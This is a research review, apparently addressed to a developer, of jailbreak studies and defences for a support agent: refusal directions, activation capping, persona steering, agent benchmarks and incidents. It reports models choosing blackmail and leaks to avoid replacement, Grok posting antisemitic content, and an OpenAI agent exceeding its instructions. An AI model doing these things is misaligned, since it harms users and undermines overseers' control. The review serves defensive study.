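| Before training | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| After sympathetic conversations | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| After warm rewriting | 49.0% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

The sympathetic conversations made three of the four models much less safe, while the warm rewriting made two less safe and two safer. Warmth itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The effect depends on the training text and the model, much as the effect of a role prompt does. Llama refused so few requests at the start that its refusals could not fall by much.

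The scoring relied on a list of about 30 refusal phrases, so it may have missed some of the warmer models' gentler refusals. Missed refusals are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 40% to 75%.

Cheung and Yang's own remedy was to train on conversations in which the user is blunt and sceptical and the assistant stays warm and calm. Compared with warm rewriting, this reduced compliance with the 300 harmful instructions on all four models. On their second safety measure, a set of 265 mostly disguised requests, Qwen's harmful answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, so the detailed results don't support their claim that both measures improved on every model. Qwen and SmolLM3 also remained slightly less safe on the 300 instructions than before any training. If the shop's developer wants a friendlier agent, a change to the system prompt is at least easy to undo, whereas undoing retraining means going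 back to an earlier copy of the model.

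## Measurements inside the model

A role prompt or a harm-first instruction can affect a model's answer only by changing the numbers the model computes to produce it. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. They have also made some models harder to jailbreak by changing the numbers directly.

### Activations and directions

A model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer adds to these numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, which give a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers can give a position on a map. A direction in that space is like "north-east" on the map. A researcher can calculate how far any activation lies in that direction and ignore everything else about it.

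Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction tied to refusal by subtracting one average from another:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

The researchers then changed the activations to see whether the models behaved differently. Before the change, the chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along r, at every layer and every token, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless instructions. This is evidence that r affects refusal, because only the activations changed.

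*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later studies that found more than one direction involved in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues, in work separate from SafeBehavior, found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still recognised the request as harmful. An instruction to assess harm would do little against such a jailbreak unless the model also acted on its assessment.

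*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests, and found a different direction for each. But steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals. A single direction can therefore be useful for controlling refusals even if it doesn't fully describe how a model refuses.

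### A probe that predicts jailbreaks

Park and colleagues looked for a similar direction to explain why role prompts changed the success of the LAA attack so much. They worked mainly with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and fitted a new direction instead of using r:

1. They took 50 attack prompts under six conditions (no role and five personalities), which gave 300 examples.
2. For each example, they recorded the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model began to answer.
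3. They labelled the example by whether the attack then succeeded.
4. They trained a probe to predict the label. The probe was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each number in the activation a weight, and its weights define the direction.

On examples left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the model began its response, its activations largely showed whether the attack would work.

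The average position of each condition along this direction correlated with its attack success rate at 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a condition's success rate is the average of the labels that the probe learned to predict, so a probe that predicts single outcomes well will usually rank the conditions correctly too. With only six conditions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. The probe may also have partly learned which requests were easy to jailbreak, since each request appeared six times and only 56 of the 300 attacks succeeded.

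A better test is whether the probe works on roles it has never seen. Park and colleagues tried it on their 15 everyday roles:

| Roles used for training | Roles used for testing | AUROC | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalities | Personalities | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Personalities | Everyday roles | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| Everyday roles | Everyday roles | 0.943 | 0.85 |

The probe still predicted individual outcomes fairly well, but a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success between roles. Park and colleagues think the probe may have learned patterns specific to one family of prompts. The shop's developer couldn't rely on such a probe to choose a safe role, and would first need attack results to train it on.

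Park and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that an activation's position along the direction causes a jailbreak to succeed. A role might weaken refusal in some other way and move the activation as a side effect. To test for cause, they would have to move the activations along their direction while keeping the prompt fixed, as Arditi and colleagues did with r.

Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts can move a model's activations in a direction associated with more refusal. Harm-first instructions might work this way too, but the direction may not be the same for every attack. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted how Llama 3.1 8B represents seven families of jailbreak. The families lay in different places, and some overlapped with harmless requests. They note that their three-dimensional plots can't be used to tell whether the families share a direction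 in the model's full activation space.

### Mapping characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of refusals. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, from reviewers and tutors to ghosts and demons. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model filtered out answers that didn't express the character, and the researchers averaged the role-playing model's activations over the rest to get the character's position. They found the position of each model's ordinary self, which they call the Assistant, in the same way.

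Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The Assistant was close to the professional extreme. They define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average activation over all characters the model fully played.

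Many of the roles that developers use, including tutor, analyst and engineer, are at the Assistant end, and the shop's support assistant would probably be there too. But a position near the Assistant doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. "Conscientious" was at the Assistant end of a similar map of traits, but a conscientious personality made the smaller Llama 2 model much easier to jailbreak with LAA. The comparison is loose because the trait map and the jailbreak test used different models. Still, LAA searches for text to add to a request, so the axis may be less useful for predicting its success than the success of attacks that change the model's character.

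### Drift away from the Assistant

Drift means that a model's activations move away from the Assistant end during a conversation. Lu and colleagues measured it by having another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. The target models had no system prompt, so the drift did not come from forgetting a developer's instructions.

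The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Practical questions could bring a model back towards the Assistant. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B, playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary questions that called for explanations, it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that assigned characters fade faster when users want practical help. The shop's customers would mostly ask questions that keep the agent near the Assistant, but an attacker can choose questions that don't.

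Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful question. Harmful answers were more common when the first answer was further from the Assistant (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52), and they were very rare at the Assistant end. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the Assistant, so distance was not the only factor.

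### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then prevented the activations from moving too far. If h is an activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the chosen limit, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The dot product h·v measures how far the activation lies towards the Assistant. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on this value. If the limit is 5, an activation at 7 stays as it is, because the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. For an activation at 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the software adds 2v and brings it back to 5.

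The best limit was the 25th percentile of the positions recorded during the mapping, which was close to the Assistant's average position. The researchers applied it to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

They tested capping on 1,100 pairs of persona jailbreaks and harmful questions, taken from the persona modulation work by Shah and colleagues. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. From those starting rates, such a reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful.

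The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using the same jailbreaks and capability tests they used to report it. They did not test the cap against attackers who adapt to it, and none of the four capability tests measures over-refusal. In a related experiment that pushed the models towards the Assistant, harmless suggestions replaced most of the harmful answers that were prevented, but some models also refused slightly more often.

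### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, combined steering towards refusal with steering away from the attacker's character. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba 7B, carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, the mechanism most language models use to draw on earlier tokens. A classifier checks the activations once per prompt, and if it classifies the request as harmful, the software adds a refusal direction throughout the answer.

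Strengthening refusal worked well against two kinds of attack. Attack success rates fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate how the answer must begin, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. Role-play attacks still succeeded 30.0% of the time, down from 81.5%. In the failures, the model often opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content. With the intervention, 169 of 200 answers began with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without it. Strengthening refusal further eventually made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

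Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the role-play text keeps pulling the model back into character as it writes. They isolated a persona direction, which is the change that the role-play text makes to the activations for a harmful request, and suppressed it. The table shows the results with a simpler version of the method:

| Intervention on Falcon-Mamba 7B | Role-play attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
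| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

With 200 requests per condition, the interval for the combination is about 13% to 23%, well below the 32% to 45% for refusal alone.

The combination didn't work reliably on other models. It failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which also use designs other than standard attention. On Mistral 7B, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, the combination lowered it only from 86.0% to 51.0%. But against a stronger persona attack on Mistral, the combination cut the success rate from 97.0% to 5.0% in a single run, while neither part alone lowered it below 77%.

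How much the refusal and persona directions overlapped depended heavily on where in the model they were measured. In the attention layer's new output, they were nearly at right angles, so removing one left the other intact. In the running total of all layers' outputs so far, they largely coincided, so suppressing the persona there also cancelled the push towards refusal, and the attack succeeded every time.

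### Two ways to counter a character

The results of the two interventions seem to conflict on how much a character matters. Capping only restores the model's usual character, yet it prevented more than half of the harmful answers, while suppressing the attacker's persona on Falcon-Mamba prevented almost none. A likely explanation is that capping moves the model towards the Assistant, whose character includes avoiding harm, whereas suppression removes the attacker's persona without replacing it. Adding the refusal direction supplies the missing tendency to refuse. The experiments used different models, attacks and judges, so this is only a plausible explanation.

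The two-direction method produced a larger relative reduction in successful attacks, 79% compared with nearly 60% for capping. But it needs a direction fitted to the particular role-play attack and a classifier that recognises the harmful request. On RWKV-6, putting requests inside a "Do Anything Now" prompt reduced the classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero. Capping needs neither an example of the attack nor a classifier, so it is more likely to work against a new role-play character.

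Bosco and Srinivasan also acknowledge that strengthening refusal through steering did no better than sending a fixed refusal whenever the same classifier fired. On a difficult set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3% with steering and to 47.5% with the fixed message. For a developer who can already run the classifier, the fixed message is simpler.

Like the constitutional adapter, both interventions need access to the model's internals. A prompt might have some of the same effects. Restating that the model is an assistant could work a little like capping, and a harm-first instruction a little like strengthening refusal. None of these experiments tested whether prompts work this way. If they do, an instruction that only adds caution might produce more disclaimers without removing the harmful content that follows them.

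### Fading attention to the system prompt

A safeguard in the system prompt may weaken because the model pays less attention to it as the conversation grows. Attention weights add up to 1, so each new message can take weight from the system prompt, as sample exchanges may take it from a task prompt.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long instructions last by giving two chatbots system prompts and having them talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Their analysis suggests that attention decay plays a part. They designed a method called split-softmax to counteract it, which compared well with two alternatives.

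Both models are now old, and the test measured obedience to instructions in general, not refusal under attack. But the result fits Lowet and Kurzeja's finding that safety prompts protected a model less when a long text separated them from the attack. Fading attention to the system prompt can't explain all drift, since Lu and colleagues' models drifted without one.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

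Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that beginning. If an attacker gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, the training does much less to prevent a harmful continuation. This would explain why attacks that dictate an agreeable opening work so well.

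*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. With standard preference training, the suppression averaged 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100. Training in stages raised it to 9.0, and the models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of an answer. Training can therefore strengthen suppression beyond an answer's opening tokens, but a developer who can only write prompts can't make this change.

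A model may still register harm after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside the model became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. These signs were hard to read from the answer's tokens, but easy to read when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This could help a separate safeguard stop a harmful answer partway through.

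Shallow training may also contribute to the disclaimers that Bosco and Srinivasan saw. A strengthened refusal could shape the opening of the response while the role-play text shaped the rest. They did not test this explanation.

### What a low temperature could change

Because temperature acts only on the finished probabilities, it doesn't change the activations for the text processed so far or the model's attention to the system prompt. Park and colleagues' probe reads the activations before the model produces any token, so its score for a given prompt is the same at every temperature.

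Low temperature can affect the fragility caused by shallow safety training because it affects which opening the software selects. If a refusal is the most probable opening, greedy decoding keeps the answer on that refusal through the first tokens, where safety training has its strongest effect.

Low temperature could influence drift only indirectly, by changing which of the model's own replies become part of the conversation. This influence is probably small, because the user's latest message predicts much of the model's position. Low temperature also does not help once an attack has made an agreeable opening the most probable one, because the model then goes on to write the text after the opening, which ordinary safety training affects least.

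## Agents with tools and incidents in deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, the harm was in the text of the answer. An agent can also cause harm by calling a tool, which means writing a structured request that other software carries out. If the shop's agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, it could refuse every question about weapons and still send a refund to a thief or email one customer's address to another.

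Tools give attackers another way to reach the model. A customer might attach an invoice that contains hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. When the agent opens the file, those instructions enter the same context as the developer's rules. Every tool result also becomes part of the prompt, so a long task adds a lot of text. By the time the agent decides whether to issue a refund, its role prompt may be thousands of tokens back, where it may have less influence on the model's output.

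### Malicious tasks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would carry out openly malicious tasks. It used 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, with four versions of each. The agents worked with simulated tools. An agent's harm score depended on how much of the task it completed, so an agent that agreed to help but used the tools badly scored low.

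In one experiment, the researchers added a basic system-prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests. They tested it on plain requests and on requests inside a jailbreak template originally written for chatbots.

| Harm score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 48.4% | 13.5% | 82.2% |
| Plain request, told to refuse harm | 16.6% | 4.6% | 69.1% |
| Jailbreak | 72.7% | 68.7% | 80.5% |
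| Jailbreak, told to refuse harm | 9.5% | 29.4% | 79.5% |

The instruction cut the jailbreak's harm score by more than half on Claude and by far more on GPT-4o, but it made almost no difference on Mistral. The effects on Claude and GPT-4o are large for one short instruction, though the models are now old. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a fixed attack template that they had tuned without the instruction in place, and they note that further work might produce a more effective template. The scores cover only malicious tasks, so they don't measure over-refusal.

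Telling the agents to reason before acting, without mentioning harm, was much less effective under attack. GPT-4o's harm score stayed at about 73% with both prompts of this kind, while Claude's fell to 60.0% with one and rose to 73.1% with the other. The instruction to refuse seems to have mattered more than the extra reasoning.

Lowering the temperature did not help against a single attempt. Under the jailbreak, average harm scores were higher at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 on all three models:

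| Harm score under the jailbreak | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Temperature 1, average | 70.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| Temperature 1, best of five tries | 83.7% | 79.7% | 90.8% |

The two-outcome formula predicts this for an attack that usually works. But an agent sampling at temperature 1 may also make more mistakes with its tools, which would lower its harm score without making it refuse more often. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The last row shows what an attacker gains by repeating the request at temperature 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not report the same comparison at temperature 0, where the gain would probably be smaller.

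### Mistakes during ordinary work

An agent can also do harm when nobody has tried to jailbreak it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, ran 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, most of them in simulated environments with tools. On average, the agents behaved safely in 30.4% of the cases with tools and 68.4% of those with only text. Most of the tool cases contained no jailbreak, while many of the text cases did. The two sets covered different situations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tools alone, but it does suggest that a good score for refusing harmful questions is weak evidence of how safely an agent will act.

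The failures included switching off every fire alarm on request and failing to raise an alarm during a fire. A model can avoid the first by refusing, but not the second, so a harm-first instruction written only to encourage refusals would not cover some of the dangers an agent faces.

Zhang and colleagues tested two safety prompts. The shorter one listed ten kinds of failure and told the agent to avoid them, and the longer one added detailed descriptions and examples. Neither helped weaker models such as Qwen 2.5 7B. Stronger models improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, initially 59.4%, stayed below 70% even with the longer prompt, which described the failures that the benchmark was designed to find. The scores came from a small fine-tuned model that matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

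A newer benchmark, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found even less benefit for some stronger models. It tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, the researchers altered a tool's response, for example by adding hostile instructions, removing data or returning an error. An agent passed only if it made the right tool calls and gave the user a correct answer.

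One study compared safety instructions, modelled on those by Zhang and colleagues, with software that checks each tool call before it runs. The software uses another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for invalid details, missing steps and unnecessary calls. If the model finds a problem, it explains it to the agent, which can try again up to twice. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

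| Change in score, in points | Safety instructions | Checks on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

For the first three models, the instructions made a difference of about two scenarios in 580. The models ran at their default temperatures, so chance could easily produce a difference that small in either direction. The result is better evidence that the instructions had little effect than that they made GPT-5.2 Pro slightly worse.

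The checks did little damage to normal work. In one set of tests with Claude Opus 4.5, they made the agent fail 2 of the 429 scenarios it had originally passed, but they corrected only 30 of the 151 it had failed.

The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent does its job correctly, and many of the failures were harmless omissions. A safety instruction could therefore have helped agents resist hostile text without changing the overall score much. The comparison may also favour the checks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the study.

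Longer tasks were harder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3% on scenarios that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2% on those that needed seven. Fading attention to the system prompt could contribute to this drop, but scores could fall without it because each extra round is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent had an independent 82.3% chance of getting each round right, it would complete all seven only about 26% of the time.

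### Hostile colleagues and conflicting goals

Developers sometimes divide a job among several agents, each with its own role prompt. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested five such systems, including a travel planner and a small software company. They secretly told one agent to stay in its role while manipulating the others into taking a harmful action. Depending on the model, the manipulation succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time.

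The other agents had ordinary specialist roles but still acted on another agent's harmful suggestions. Nöther and colleagues did not run the systems without roles, so the roles may have prevented some attacks. They found that a separate monitor reading the agents' messages was an effective defence.

In these systems, only the messaging agent could send messages and only the file agent could change files. The software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the prompt says. For the shop's agent, a refund cap in the software is more dependable than one in the role prompt. But an attacker can still get an agent to misuse the permissions it has left, as the manipulated agents did.

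An agent's own goal can also lead it to break a rule. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The agents then learned that the company planned to replace them or had changed direction in a way that conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer in the study sometimes chose blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Explicit instructions against these actions made them less frequent but came nowhere near eliminating them.

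Lynch and colleagues designed the scenarios so that harmful acts were almost the only way for an agent to protect its position or goal, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The results still show a weakness of prohibitions, because the models could break a rule that directly covered the situation without an attacker urging them to. In a similar set-up, the general safety prompt in the tests of trained adapters also failed to reduce leaks.

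### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few lines in its system prompt were apparently part of the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

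xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the three instructions that the company blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts instead of refusing to respond.

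None of the three lines was an instruction to praise Hitler, and two would look harmless in a friendly support agent's prompt. If xAI's account is right, the instructions to match users and keep them engaged conflicted with the model's refusals, which is a case of competing objectives. The shop's developer could create a milder form of this problem by telling the agent to match each customer's tone.

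The prompt may not have been the whole cause. xAI was investigating its own product, and its explanation does not report how often the bot behaved this way with and without each line. Engadget points out that some of the extremist replies were unprompted, which is hard to explain as imitation of users' posts. xAI had also recently changed its published instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it drew on probably contributed as well.

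A few days later, xAI had a separate problem with its newer model, Grok 4, which looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that xAI changed the prompt and said it was also working on a fix to the model, whereas it blamed only the prompt for the extremist posts.

The *New York Times* compared Grok's answers after successive changes to its prompt. By July 11, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour quickly by editing its prompt, but an edit may affect some subjects much more than others.

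### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI companies reported agents that broke explicit instructions or exceeded their permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI used internally. In one case, the model followed directions that came with a public task instead of a narrower instruction about where to post its results. OpenAI paused access after this and other incidents, and later restored limited access with stronger monitoring. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions improved their behaviour. This supports the concern that a role prompt or safety instruction may lose its influence as a task goes on.

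These incidents show that instructions can fail in real use, but not how often. A company reports the occasions when an agent broke a rule, not the much larger number of tasks in which it may have followed it. The reports also have no comparison group of agents doing the same work with a different role or no safety instruction, so they can't show whether the prompt made failures more or less common. In many cases no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI's model was trying to finish a task its users had given it, which is a different problem from a visitor trying to jailbreak the shop's agent.

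OpenAI came closer to a controlled comparison when it added new safeguards and replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, the model didn't always take the same actions in the replays, and OpenAI designed them to test the monitoring system, not the wording of the model's instructions.
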